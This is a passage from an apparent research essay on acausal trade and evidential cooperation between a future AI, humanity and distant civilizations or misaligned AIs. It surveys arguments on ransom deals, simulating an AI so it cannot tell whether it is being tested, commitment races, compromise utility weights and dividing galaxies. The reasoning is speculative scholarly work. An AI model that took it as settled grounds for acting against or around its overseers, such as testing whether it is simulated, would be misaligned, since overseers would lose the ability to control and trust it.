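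Soares had argued that decision theory would not save us from an unaligned AI. An agent that follows functional decision theory cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. Humans who release an AI today can't read its mind well enough to tell whether it will keep a promise, so they would release a traitor as readily as an honest trader. To the AI, they are like a rock with "cooperate" written on it, which cooperates whatever the AI plans to do. LessWrong's wiki entry *acausal trade* gives similar conditions. Both sides must be smart enough to predict each other, and the weaker side must have something worthwhile to offer. Humans today meet neither condition, but the buyer in Matolcsi's proposal is a civilization with superintelligence and many planets.

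Matolcsi sets out and answers three objections that Soares made to this stronger version. The first is that success may be so rare that the successful branches have too little to trade. If humanity were 75 lucky coin flips away from success, only about one branch in 40 billion trillion would succeed, and all the matter in those branches would barely be enough to secure one star for the other branches. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are anywhere near that bad. He adds that the trade could include branches that separated from ours 200 years ago, when more was still undecided.

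The second is that the survivors would have to guess what the AI wants. There may be as many AIs that want giant gold obelisks as want paperclips, and the survivors can't satisfy all of them. Matolcsi thinks simulations remove this problem, because the simulated AI doesn't have to be a copy of the real one. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants corkscrews, and one of them is real and the other simulated. If neither can tell which it is, both have reason to give up a planet.

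Soares replies that the real AI could probably tell it was not in a simulation, because its code and history would fit the kind of world that physics actually produces. Simulators would have to guess among an enormous number of plausible worlds and could run only a few. This part of the dispute depends on how much a new AI could infer about its origins before it had to decide, which nobody knows yet.

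The third is that successful civilizations might prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi concedes that this trade is bad for total utilitarians, since it gives up several planets in one world to save one in another. But the trade needs only a small group of people who would rather save their unlucky relatives, and he intends to be one of them.

Civilizations could also treat the arrangement as insurance, and agree to it before they know who will succeed. Suppose each promises a millionth of its resources if it succeeds. If only one in a thousand does, and finding and compensating the AIs uses up all but a thousandth of the promised resources, each failed civilization still gets a trillionth of a universe's resources. Soares thinks few would want us in the pool, just as people wouldn't share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. The natural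 reply is that civilizations could agree earlier, as people could join the insurance pool at age ten, before any of them had started smoking. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, a 2026 paper from Forethought, likewise argues that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty about the future, so people have to make them before they have time to reflect much.

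The debate suggests that a small ransom may be possible, but gives little reason to hope that an AI will hand over half the universe. If people care enough about humans in less fortunate worlds, an AI aligned with us would still have a reason to use planets to make paperclips, obelisks or whatever else a distant unaligned AI might want.

### Threats and commitment races

An agent that responds to offers may also respond to threats. Another civilization could plan to harm something the AI cares about unless the AI serves that civilization's values. Soares argues that an agent should refuse to give in, because giving in makes threats worthwhile. If the other civilization predicts a refusal, it has nothing to gain by making the threat.

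Soares applied this to schemes for simulating many copies of an AI and punishing those that harmed humans, and he expected the AI to ignore them. Matolcsi also rejects such schemes, mainly on moral grounds. He says his own proposal isn't a threat, because a simulated AI that refuses can keep running on a server, and for most goals it is no worse off than if nobody had simulated it.

But it can be hard to tell a threat from an offer. Suppose a civilization has always devoted a galaxy to happy animals for its own reasons, and now plans to stop unless the AI makes paperclips. Whether that is a threat depends on what the civilization would have done if it had never thought of the AI, and two agents who can't communicate may disagree about that. An AI would turn down some good trades if it refused everything resembling a threat, but being too trusting would encourage others to exploit it.

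Bargaining creates a related problem even when nobody threatens anyone. Suppose a trade would produce 10 units of benefit for two AIs to divide. If the first commits to accepting no less than 8, the second does best to settle for 2. But the second could make the same commitment, and if both do, there is no trade. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents who care only about consequences can end up racing to commit first.

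Such a race can happen even between distant agents. When agents are in contact, the winner is usually the one whose commitment becomes visible first, but when they can only predict each other, a crude and stubborn commitment may win because it is easy to predict. The cleverer agent then loses out by predicting it. Kokotajlo argues that agents have strong incentives to become updateless as soon as possible, which amounts to making many commitments at once. An AI that hurries may commit before it understands game theory or knows which other agents exist, while one that waits may have to give way to every agent that didn't wait.

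Intelligence alone may not be enough for superintelligent agents to escape commitment races. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains that conflict always leaves both sides worse off than some agreement they could have reached, but a strategy that was best given what an agent knew at the time can still end in conflict. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, proposed that an agent should not simulate the others until it has made its own commitment. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the full proposal might stop a small overlap between two agents' demands from turning into a disaster.

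Evidential cooperation largely escapes this problem, since an agent who expects others to choose as she does gains nothing by being stubborn. Traders might avoid it by rewarding fairness. An AI could decide what division it considers fair and choose a policy under which its partner does best by accepting that division. The partner then has no reason to race and benefits from making its acceptance easy to predict. But if the partner has built its policy the same way around a different idea of fairness, the two may still fail to agree.

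## How much weight alien values would get

Evidential cooperators don't have to compete to offer the most, but each still has to decide how much to give. If an AI valued a benefit to an alien civilization at a thousandth of an equal benefit to humanity, it would help only when helping required giving up almost nothing. If it valued the two equally, it might use most of its galaxies to benefit aliens, since their civilizations presumably far outnumber ours.

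### When every agent is in the same position

The calculation is simplest when all the agents face the same choice. Oesterheld imagines *n* agents whose decisions are perfectly correlated. Each can either produce *u* units of value for itself or pick *k* members of the group at random and produce *h* units for each.

If we serve ourselves, everyone else does the same, and we end up with *u*. If we help, all *n* agents help. Each of them has a *k*/*n* chance of picking us, so we can expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *h* = *kh*. Helping is therefore better exactly when

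*kh* > *u*.

The size of the group cancels out, and our own values get no priority. An agent should give up 10 units for itself if it can instead give 11 units to one stranger, or 0.02 units to each of a thousand strangers.

This result depends on the generous assumptions that all the agents have equally good opportunities, that their units of value are comparable, and that a benefit to one neither helps nor harms the rest. Oesterheld calls this symmetry unrealistic and offers the calculation only as an illustration.

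The result also depends on assuming perfect correlation. If our helping made each of the others only 10 percentage points more likely to help, we would expect about *kh*/10 in return, and a stranger's unit would count for a tenth as much as one of ours. That weight is right only if nobody else shares our values. If many agents do, the weight again depends on how strongly we correlate with strangers compared with those agents.

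### Agents in unequal positions

Real civilizations would differ in what they own and what they can offer. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three players who reason alike can send each other cake but can't talk. As the first player, you like vanilla twice as much as strawberry. The second player likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and the third likes both equally. You own one cake of each flavour, the second player owns three vanilla cakes, and the third owns one strawberry cake.

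A cake of a player's less favoured flavour counts as 1 unit. Suppose you end up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, the second player with one strawberry, and the third with two vanilla. Your total then rises from 3 to 5, the second player's from 3 to 4, and the third's from 1 to 2. But countless other divisions would also leave everyone better off, so it is no longer obvious what cooperating means. If you send the second player some strawberry cake, it is hard to say how much vanilla you should expect in return, or from whom.

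Agents in unequal positions may still make the same general decisions. Finnveden's example in *Asymmetric ECL* is deciding to be more inclined to help other value systems. It is fairly clear what the same decision would be for another agent, even if the two agents then do quite different things.

Oesterheld proposes that all the cooperators adopt a single *compromise utility function*, a weighted sum of their separate utility functions, and that each maximize that function in its own location. For two civilizations with utility functions *U*₁ and *U*₂, the sum would be *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂, where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights.

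The reason for using a sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If the compromise ranks gambles by expected utility, as each cooperator does, and if it ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever every cooperator does, then it must rank them by a weighted sum of the cooperators' utilities. This rules out, for instance, maximizing the utility of whichever cooperator is worst off. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and an agent that gave all the weight to its own utility would meet both conditions.

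There is a separate argument that everyone should use the same weights. Suppose the AI counts each alien unit as a third of a human one, and the aliens count each human unit as a third of one of theirs. The AI keeps helping until the next step would trade 1 human unit for 3 alien units, and the aliens stop at the corresponding point. If both then go one step further, each side loses 1 unit and gains 3, so they stopped too early.

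Oesterheld used a similar example to argue against favouring one's own values, but had no general proof. Treutlein later proved that unless everyone maximizes the same weighted sum, they miss gains they could all have shared. His proof assumes additive separability, and it assumes that each agent can smoothly trade off one value against another.

Civilizations can all use the same weights and still differ in how much influence they have. If we have little idea what a civilization wants, its values will seldom change what we do, however much weight they have.

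### Choosing the weights

Giving every civilization equal weight sounds fair, but it has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale for each civilization's utility function. Harsanyi defended equal weights by asking what people would choose before they knew who they were going to be, and updateless agents decide from a similar position. The scales have to be chosen because utility functions have no natural scale. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 leaves its preferences and behaviour unchanged, but makes its utility count 100 times as much in a sum. For example, we could write the second player's value for cake as 4 for strawberry and 1 for vanilla, or just as correctly as 400 and 100.

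People roughly compare their feelings with each other's by assuming that similar bodies and reactions go with similar feelings. That assumption is much less safe for another species, and an alien AI might not have feelings at all. Even with a complete record of its choices, we would know only how it ranks its options, not whether its strongest preference matters more or less than one of ours.

One method is to set each agent's worst possible outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Oesterheld objects that this can favour agents who are easy to please. For example, one agent might care mainly about a state that is hardly ever attainable, while another divides all outcomes into good and bad, and most decisions affect which she gets. The second agent's score can often move from 0 to 1 while the first agent's barely changes, so the compromise nearly always favours the second.

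*Variance normalization* instead scales the utility functions so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes. Under certain assumptions, this gives every agent the same voting power, so it is a natural way to give each civilization one vote. Oesterheld considers it promising, but Treutlein rejects it because it can leave a cooperator worse off than if she had not cooperated. In his counterexample, the first player can give up 1 unit to provide the second with 3, while the second can offer nothing in return. Their utilities vary equally, so they get equal weight, and the compromise requires the first player to give up her unit for nothing.

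With equal votes, a side's weight also doesn't depend on what it contributes. If a millionaire and a beggar agree to give their preferences equal weight, the millionaire spends half her fortune on the beggar's wishes and gets very little back. An AI with a billion galaxies would be in the same position if it made this agreement with a civilization that had only one. The weights could instead depend on the resources each value system brings to the compromise.

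A more direct approach is to choose weights under which everyone expects the same gain. This still requires a common scale, but a mistake about the scale does less harm because everyone still gains something. The baseline for measuring the gain is less clear, since an agent could compare the compromise with a world where nobody cooperates or with one where only she refuses. Suitable weights also may not exist. In the cake example, unless there is a tie, any set of weights gives all the strawberry cake to one player and all the vanilla to one player, so at least one of the three gets no cake.

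Agents may also want to change the weights as they learn more. Oesterheld describes two players who will each control part of a cake machine tomorrow but don't yet know which flavour it makes. The first values strawberry at 2 and vanilla at 1, and the second does the reverse. Suppose each can send one cake to himself or 1.2 cakes to the other. If they give both players' values equal weight, the player who prefers that flavour gets all 2.2 cakes, which are worth 4.4 units to him. Before they know the flavour, each player expects 2.2 units, compared with 1.5 if both plan to keep their own cake.

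If the machine makes vanilla, the first player gets nothing and will want to renegotiate. The players could switch to weights under which each sends cake to the other. But if they had planned to switch, each would have expected only 1.8 units, so both do better in expectation by committing to the original weights. Oesterheld doubts that the weights would shift much in practice, because an agent would need to know a lot about the whole universe to tell who was gaining from the compromise. This argument is weaker for an AI that can simulate other civilizations.

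### Treutlein's bargaining model

Treutlein chooses an outcome first and derives the weights from it, so he doesn't have to fix the scales in advance. He models evidential cooperation as a bargaining problem, even though the parties never exchange offers. A bargaining solution selects one of the outcomes the parties could bring about together. It has to take account of the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if there is no agreement.

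He favours the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point. In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, if each spends 2 units of their resource on Bob's values, Alice gains 1 and Bob gains 0.84 compared with each serving only their own values, so the product is 0.84. The product is highest, at about 0.89, when each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values, in which case Alice gains 1.3 and Bob gains 0.68.

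Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by 100 would make each of these products 100 times larger, so the same outcome would still be best. Nobody has to compare Alice's units of utility with Bob's. The weights follow from the outcome. At that outcome, another unit of the resource is worth 1 to Alice and about 0.52 to Bob, so a weighted sum that leads to it has to count each of Bob's units of utility about 1.9 times as much as each of Alice's.

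Treutlein suggests that Nash's solution could be a Schelling point for distant civilizations, since it is simple, follows from several short lists of plausible requirements, and results from models in which people take turns making offers. He also reports finding more than ten times as many papers about it on Google Scholar as about its main rival, though he grants that this may be partly because Nash is famous and his solution came first. What human economists study is weak evidence about aliens. The solution's simplicity is better evidence, but it doesn't show that aliens would agree on what counts as a gain.

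Cooperators also don't know exactly who their partners are. In the full model, every civilization has a *type*, which covers its values and opportunities. It knows its own type and has beliefs about how common other types are. If there are very many civilizations, almost all of a civilization's expected utility comes from what others do, and each type contributes in proportion to how common the civilization believes that type to be.

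These beliefs can greatly reduce the weight of other values. Suppose two types have equal resources, and each thinks that any other civilization has probability *q* of being the other type. The table, calculated from Treutlein's formulas, shows what each type would give and gain under the Nash solution in two cases. In the first, utility grows with the square root of the resources spent. In the second, it grows with their logarithm, and each civilization has a billion units to spend.

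| *q* | Share given to the other type's values (square root) | Gain over serving oneself (square root) | Share given (logarithm) | Gain (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9% |

With square-root returns, halving *q* from 50% to 25% cuts the share each side gives by four-fifths. Armstrong called this a "double decrease", because each side gives less and also expects to meet the other less often. Logarithmic returns flatten faster, so the first units of help remain worth giving even when partners are rare. In this model, doubting that the other type decides as we do has the same effect as doubting that it is common.

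Treutlein also asks whether cooperating would be rational for each agent given what it believes. In a Nash equilibrium (which is different from the Nash solution), no player could do better by changing only her own action, and in this model that means everyone serves their own values. He therefore uses Spohn's *dependency equilibrium*, a set of beliefs about how the players' actions are correlated, under which each player takes only actions that have the highest expected utility given that she takes them. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma are sure to make the same choice, joint cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

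Whether universal cooperation is better than universal defection can depend on the number of players. In one example, each player holds one of two sets of values and thinks any other player is equally likely to hold either. A cooperator provides 2 units to every player, while a defector provides 3 units to each player who shares her values, including herself, and nothing to the rest. With only one other player, each player expects 4 units on average if everyone cooperates and 4.5 if everyone defects. With ten others, she expects 22 from cooperation and 18 from defection, so cooperation can be a dependency equilibrium.

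But the test excludes very little. Treutlein proves that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if every type does at least as well as it would by serving itself. Both the Nash solution and no cooperation meet that condition. An AI that believed in cooperating could therefore have consistent beliefs, but the model doesn't show that it should have them.

The model also does not specify the disagreement point. The natural choice is the outcome when everyone serves themselves, but a bargainer can sometimes do better by threatening something worse. In one example, using threats as the disagreement point leaves a player with 2.75 units. This outcome is still a dependency equilibrium, even though she would have had 3 units if both players had served themselves.

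A compromise may also be unstable because some members would do better without the rest. Treutlein describes three civilizations that would each get 3 units alone. The first two can help each other a lot, but the third can do little for anyone. The Nash solution gives the first two about 4.3 each and the third about 5.7, although the first two could get 5 each by leaving the third out. He proves that a stable arrangement always exists under additive separability, but sometimes every stable arrangement leaves someone worse off than with no cooperation. He doesn't settle which stable arrangement civilizations should choose.

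Finally, the model assumes that all civilizations have the same prior beliefs and know that they do. Treutlein considers this assumption unrealistic, at least for cooperation among humans, and is unsure how much of the model would hold without it.

### Finnveden's estimate

A bargaining model gives a number for the weight only once someone specifies the beliefs and opportunities. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* uses a simpler model to make a rough estimate.

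Let *v* be the overlap between our universe-wide values and another civilization's. It is 1 if we care about benefits to that civilization's values as much as benefits to our own, and 0 if we don't care about benefits to its values at all. Let *f* be the average of *v* across civilizations. Suppose we can benefit either our own values by *x* units or a random civilization's values by 1 unit. Without acausal cooperation, the second option is worth *f* to us, so we should help the other civilization if *x* is less than *f*.

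Now let *c* be our correlation with a given civilization, meaning how much our choosing an option raises its chance of choosing the matching one. If we serve ourselves, that civilization becomes more likely by *c* to produce *x* units for its own values, which are worth *xv* to us. If we help, it becomes more likely by *c* to help a random civilization, which is worth *f* to us. Writing Σ for a sum over all civilizations, serving ourselves is worth *x*Σ*cv* and helping is worth *f*Σ*c*. We should therefore help if

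*x* < *f* × Σ*c*/Σ*cv*.

Evidential cooperation has multiplied the weight on a random civilization's values by Σ*c*/Σ*cv*. To estimate this, Finnveden defines *a* as our average correlation with other civilizations, weighted by how much their values overlap with ours, and *b* as the same average weighted by how much they don't. If there are *N* civilizations, then Σ*cv* = *afN* and Σ*c*(1 − *v*) = *b*(1 − *f*)*N*. These two sums add up to Σ*c*, so the multiplier is

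Σ*c*/Σ*cv* = 1 + ((1 − *f*)/*f*) × (*b*/*a*).

The new weight is *f* times this, or *f* + (1 − *f*)(*b*/*a*). The first term would be there without any acausal cooperation, because it comes from what we and the aliens both want. Evidential cooperation adds the second term.

Finnveden bases his guess for *f* on his uncertainty about what he would value on reflection. He thinks there is a one-third chance that he would value something fairly simple, such as pleasure, and that in that case a third of evolved civilizations with universe-wide values would agree with him. Otherwise, his values would depend on many accidents of human history, and he would value benefits to evolved aliens 10% as much as benefits to his own values. So *f* is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1, or about 0.18. He feels "pretty clueless" about *b*/*a* and picks one-third.

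With these numbers, the multiplier is 1 + (0.82/0.18) × (1/3), or about 2.5, and the weight rises from 0.18 to about 0.45. An AI should then help a random civilization by 1 unit unless it could use the same resources to benefit human values by more than 0.45 units. Finnveden writes of the inputs, "Obviously those numbers were terrible", and suspects that with much more thought he would put the multiplier between 1.5 and 10.

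The result depends heavily on *b*/*a*. The table keeps *f* at 0.18.

| *b*/*a* | Multiplier | Weight on a random civilization's values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| 1/10 | 1.5 | 0.26 |
| 1/100 | 1.05 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.18 |

If we correlate as strongly with agents who have different values as with those who share ours, a random civilization's values get the same weight as our own, as in Oesterheld's symmetric case. If *b*/*a* is zero, evidential cooperation adds no weight, and alien values count only to the extent that they overlap with ours. DiGiovanni expects agents to correlate much more with those who share their values, so he would probably choose one of the lower rows. Finnveden puts the ratio at 10% or more for people with different values, and would be surprised if random alien values deserved more than half the weight of ours.

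A large multiplier doesn't imply a large weight. If *f* were only 0.01 and *b*/*a* were still one-third, the multiplier would be 34, but the weight would be 0.34, lower than when *f* is 0.18. The multiplier can exceed 1/*f* only if we correlate more strongly with agents who don't share our values than with those who do. Otherwise, a multiplier of 10, the top of the range from 1.5 to 10, requires *f* to be 0.1 or less.

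The formula leaves out civilizations that care only about their own surroundings, since they have no comparable choice and *c* is zero for them. It assumes that the rest face much the same choice as we do and would value our help about as much as we would value theirs. Finnveden calls this "a bit shaky" but acceptable for a first attempt. The assumption also reintroduces the problem of comparing utilities, because if we could provide 1 unit of help but aliens could typically provide 100, or only 0.01, our choice and theirs might not match at all.

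### Distant misaligned AIs

These estimates cover only civilizations whose values come from evolved creatures. Other civilizations may have lost control to a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals that its makers didn't want. Such an AI could also cooperate with distant agents, so an AI aligned with human values might have reason to serve the misaligned AI's goals.

Finnveden thinks that including misaligned AIs would barely change the value of helping random civilizations. He doesn't expect them to control many more civilizations than evolved values do, and he thinks we have less reason to cooperate with the AIs, partly because their minds probably differ more from ours, which makes our choices weaker evidence about what they do. Adding a second group of about the same size, whose members we have less reason to cooperate with, can at most double the value of helping.

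The point about different minds applies to people today, but it may not apply to an AI aligned with human values. Such an AI might reason more like a distant misaligned AI than like the creatures that built either of them. If so, it would have more reason than we do to cooperate with misaligned AIs. The estimate of how many misaligned AIs exist is also a guess. If most civilizations fail to align their AIs, misaligned AIs could control far more of the universe than agents with evolved values do, and cooperating with them could matter more than cooperating with evolved aliens.

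## What would change in the use of resources

How many galaxies an AI should use for alien values depends on the weight it gives those values, how quickly extra galaxies stop being useful for human values, and whether the AI can make anything that aliens would want.

### Dividing a hundred galaxies

Imagine, purely as an illustration, an AI that divides 100 galaxies, using *x* of them for human values and the rest for alien ones. Human value grows as ln(*x*), the natural logarithm of *x*, so every doubling adds the same amount. Alien value grows by one unit per galaxy, and the AI gives each of those units a weight of *w*. It therefore maximizes

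ln(*x*) + *w*(100 − *x*).

If *x* galaxies are already used for human values, one more adds about 1/*x* to human value, while using it for alien values adds *w*. The AI should stop adding to the human share when the two are equal, at *x* = 1/*w*. If *w* is 0.05, human values get 20 galaxies and alien values get 80. If *w* is 0.02, each side gets 50, and at 0.01 or below, human values get everything. An AI with a million galaxies and a *w* of 0.05 would still use only 20 for human values, because 1/*w* doesn't depend on the total.

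With other curves, the same weights lead to very different divisions. If both kinds of value are linear, meaning that every galaxy adds as much as the last, human values get all 100 galaxies when *w* is below 1 and none when it is above 1. If both are logarithmic, the galaxies divide between human and alien values in the ratio 1 to *w*. Treutlein found a similar proportional split in his bargaining model when both sides had logarithmic returns. The table gives the number of galaxies left for human values.

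| Weight *w* | Human value logarithmic, alien value linear | Both logarithmic | Both linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 98 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33 | 0 |

The table shows that the shape of human values matters as much as the weight. Finnveden's rough weight of 0.45 would give aliens about 31 galaxies if both kinds of value were logarithmic and none if both were linear. The table isn't a forecast, because units of value aren't comparable across columns, and if human value grew as 10 ln(*x*), the human share in the first case would be 10/*w*.

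### Satiable and hungry values

Bostrom describes human values as "resource-satiable", because we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An agent with linear values would be indifferent, since both options give it one galaxy on average. An agent that values *x* galaxies at ln(1 + *x*) would value the certain galaxy at 0.69 and the gamble at 0.05.

An AI with satiable goals is a better partner, because it gives up little by using its hundredth galaxy for someone else. Bostrom suggests that the cosmic host may care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about what it wants. If failed alignment tends to produce AIs that want unlimited resources, the host might prefer that we succeed at alignment. But if such failures all led to the same goal, and most of the host consisted of AIs with that goal, the host might welcome another one even if it wanted unlimited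 resources.

This is difficult to apply to acausal cooperation because only universe-wide values benefit from what distant civilizations do, and our preference for the guaranteed galaxy may come mostly from values that concern our own region. One galaxy is enough for a great many people to live well, but someone who wants as many happy lives as possible might find the hundredth galaxy as useful as the first.

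Suppose 20 galaxies satisfy everything people want for their own region, and their universe-wide values are linear. The other 80 galaxies could go to those values or to alien ones. If alien values are linear too, the choice is again all or nothing, however easily our local wants are satisfied. Compromise is easier if universe-wide human values also have diminishing returns within each region. People have such values if they prefer some art and knowledge everywhere to a vast amount in one place.

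### What aliens might want from our region

Finnveden's two basic guesses about aliens are that they would rather have more space than less and would prefer cooperative neighbours to belligerent ones. Both guesses are useful if the AI might meet the aliens. But a civilization that can never reach this part of the universe has no use for space here. It might instead care about how things go here, even though it will never see them.

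Oesterheld calls preferences of this kind "far values", as opposed to "near values" about an agent's own surroundings. The two can conflict. For example, many people who want cannabis to be legal would be uneasy if their own daughter smoked it regularly. The AI only needs to know what aliens want for strangers, not how they want their friends to behave.

Some evidence comes from how people think about remote societies. The psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues (2013) asked participants to imagine society in 2050 if, for example, marijuana had become legal or atheists much more numerous. Participants supported such a change today if they expected it to make people more caring and moral. No other expected effect, such as one on wealth, technology or crime, mattered as reliably. If aliens are similar, they may care more about whether the inhabitants of our galaxies treat one another well than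 about how advanced those inhabitants are.

Oesterheld regards this as tentative. The researchers didn't ask separately about how well people's lives would go, so the participants may have valued kindness as a sign that they would go well. People also disagree about what moral behaviour is, and findings in social psychology often fail to replicate.

Evolution gives some reason to expect similar concerns in aliens, since most civilizations presumably descend from creatures that evolved. Natural selection can favour caring about others who can reciprocate. It can also favour holding grudges, though only in social species that remember who wronged them. Oesterheld is reasonably confident that many aliens want at least some other agents' preferences to be satisfied. He also argues that any species that builds a civilization needs abstract thought to plan ahead and live in large groups. If abstract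 thought shapes far values in similar ways everywhere, aliens' far values may resemble ours more than their near values do.

Cultural evolution affects which members of a civilization take up acausal cooperation. People with unusual values have more to gain from cooperating, and the idea appeals to those who enjoy abstract philosophy. But early adopters may differ from later ones, as computer users in 1970 differed from those today. Selection also occurs among civilizations. Those that destroy themselves or never spread into space will shape little of the universe, so Oesterheld thinks their values should get less weight.

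All of this evidence comes from one planet. We can easily invent evolutionary stories that make our values look universal, or assume that aliens would agree with us if they thought harder. Oesterheld compares this assumption to a mother's belief that everyone would put her son first if they spent enough time with him. We can also infer much less from evolution about what misaligned AIs want than about what aliens want.

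### Whether we know enough to act

Many people have objected to Oesterheld that, because we know so little about alien values, we should just pursue our own. A related worry is that values may be *fragile*, meaning that getting one detail wrong ruins the result. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that understands nearly everything about human values except boredom, and fills the universe with repetitions of a single wonderful experience. An AI trying to please aliens could make the same sort of mistake and waste a galaxy's resources on something nobody wants.

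Oesterheld's answer to the objection is that we don't know how common our own values are either. If everyone on Earth shared them, we might reasonably give little weight to any other particular set. But people value many different things, so we have no reason to think our own values are especially common in the universe.

He also doubts that values are quite as fragile as Yudkowsky says, since endlessly repeated happiness would still be much better than a world full of suffering. And the AI doesn't have to please any particular species. If values vary gradually between species, an AI that slightly misses one species' values will still please another. But we don't know whether they do. They may instead form small, isolated clusters, in which case a near miss may please nobody.

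I think Oesterheld is right that we have no special reason to expect our values to be common. But the AI would still know much more about what humans want than about what aliens want, so it could use a galaxy more productively for human values. Suppose it has 50 equally likely guesses about what aliens would like, only one of which is right. If it acts on one guess, a galaxy's expected value to aliens falls to a fiftieth of what it would be if the AI knew the right one. In the first version of the example, this cuts the effective weight from 0.05 to 0.001, so human values get all 100 galaxies. A project that aliens would welcome under half of the guesses has an effective weight of 0.025 and leaves 40 galaxies for human values. The less the AI knows, the more it should favour projects that many different aliens might like.

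### Uses that survive our ignorance

One such use is to prevent outcomes that are bad by almost all values. Oesterheld notes that people disagree about whether to fill the universe with concentrated pleasure or with varied human societies, but almost all want to avoid war, suffering, premature death and extinction. He imagines a distant civilization whose billions of citizens are happy and law-abiding but enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent creatures every year. He suspects that anyone who cares about such remote, ugly aliens will probably care about their victims too. By the same reasoning, many distant observers might think badly of us if we spread our current treatment of animals to other galaxies.

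Finnveden says we should perhaps give more weight to reducing suffering, because more aliens may share our dislike of it than our particular vision of a good future. If ten times as many shared the dislike as the vision, but our choices correlated with theirs only half as strongly, reducing suffering would become five times as valuable relative to pursuing that vision. Finnveden says he has thought less about this than about anything else on his list of practical implications.

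The AI could favour widely shared values. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Oesterheld thinks that care and fairness are easier to promote on behalf of strangers, because the other three usually concern a particular group. A civilization that values loyalty to its own rulers gains nothing when humans are loyal to theirs. Fairness is also hard to promote, because people disagree about whether it requires or forbids redistributing wealth.

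Finnveden applies a similar idea to people who disagree about which universe-wide values should shape the future. They should put fewer resources into competing with each other and more into things both sides want, such as preventing catastrophes, because doing so is evidence that their distant counterparts do the same. He doubts this makes much practical difference now, since rivalries such as the one between the United States and China are not mainly about universe-wide values.

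If everyone served only the most popular values, civilizations with rare ones would get little in return. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* describes agents with unusual goals who work on a project that most others favour, trusting that someone else will help them. But if even they choose the popular project, they have little reason to expect anyone to work on their own goals. An AI aligned with human values faces the same problem. If it prevents suffering, it gets evidence that aliens are preventing suffering too, which most people would welcome. But it doesn't get evidence that anyone is serving the distinctively human part of our values.

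The AI could also leave some galaxies uncommitted until it knows more. Bostrom suggests keeping the option to use resources for moral ends until we hear from the host or come closer to its level of understanding. He notes that a century's delay may seem negligible on an astronomical timescale. Finnveden would leave most such decisions to future agents, who will know more about other values and will have to decide what to do with the universe.

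Waiting helps aliens only if whoever controls the galaxies later is still willing to help. Bostrom warns that cosmic norms might require something of us now. If the AI learns what aliens choose while it waits, it may lose its evidential reason to help them.

### Restraint towards neighbours

An expanding AI may encounter other civilizations. It can benefit them without understanding their values by leaving them room to pursue those values. Finnveden once estimated that if we never claimed the space we could reach before aliens, only about a third of it would remain empty. If so, other civilizations would otherwise have claimed about two-thirds of the AI's galaxies, and an AI that gave weight to alien values would have a reason to leave some of those galaxies alone.

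Finnveden adds that human extinction from causes other than AI would be slightly less bad than it seems, since aliens would get some of the space. He thinks this effect is minor and unlikely to reduce the value of preventing such extinction by more than half. He thinks how an AI would treat other civilizations matters more, and is particularly concerned that it might be spiteful or have values that make it unwilling to compromise.

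The AI has ordinary strategic reasons to treat its neighbours well, and it also has an acausal one. Its restraint is evidence that distant civilizations are sparing their own neighbours, some of whom may have values like ours.

The same consideration could lead an AI to make peace between other civilizations. Suppose two of them face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 units if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim nothing. Oesterheld assumes that both sets of values are equally common in the universe, so an evidential cooperator counts them equally. The total is then 4 units if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. The AI therefore gains a unit for each side it persuades to cooperate, even if it has no stake of its own in the conflict. But Bostrom cautions that clumsy meddling can do harm or draw outsiders into the conflict.

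If the AI is one of the two sides, cooperating still raises the total, whatever its neighbour does. But if the two deal with each other repeatedly and the AI always cooperates, the neighbour could defect every time and collect 3 units instead of 2. The AI might therefore have to punish some defections.

### The cost of being wrong

If an AI acts on the reasoning behind acausal cooperation and that reasoning is wrong, it uses galaxies for other agents' values with no benefit to human values. Suppose *w* would be 0.05 if the reasoning were right and zero if it were wrong, and the AI thinks it 40% likely to be right. Its expected weight is then 0.02, so in the first version of the example it uses 50 galaxies for aliens. If the reasoning is wrong, human value is ln(50), or about 3.9, instead of ln(100), or about 4.6. If the AI had put the probability at 20% or less, it would have kept all 100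 galaxies for human values.

A mistake about the shape of human values could do more harm. If they were really linear, giving up those 50 galaxies would have deprived humans of half of what they could have had. Any distant AI that shared our values and reasoned in the same way would have made the same sacrifice.

Cooperation can also fail in practice even if the theory is sound. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* warns that an agent who makes too many mistakes in applying the theory may end up worse off than if she had never heard of it. For instance, she might believe she is following an impartial rule while choosing whatever suits her own values. Distant agents who reason as she does will then favour their own values, and she will miss the gains she expected.

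The damage also depends on why the AI is helping. Oesterheld points out that if acausal cooperation doesn't work, an AI built to care directly about alien values would be much worse for us than one built to pursue human values. An AI that cooperates only for the sake of human values could stop if it discovered that there were no other civilizations. It couldn't recover the galaxies it had already used, which is a reason to start with forms of help that use few resources.

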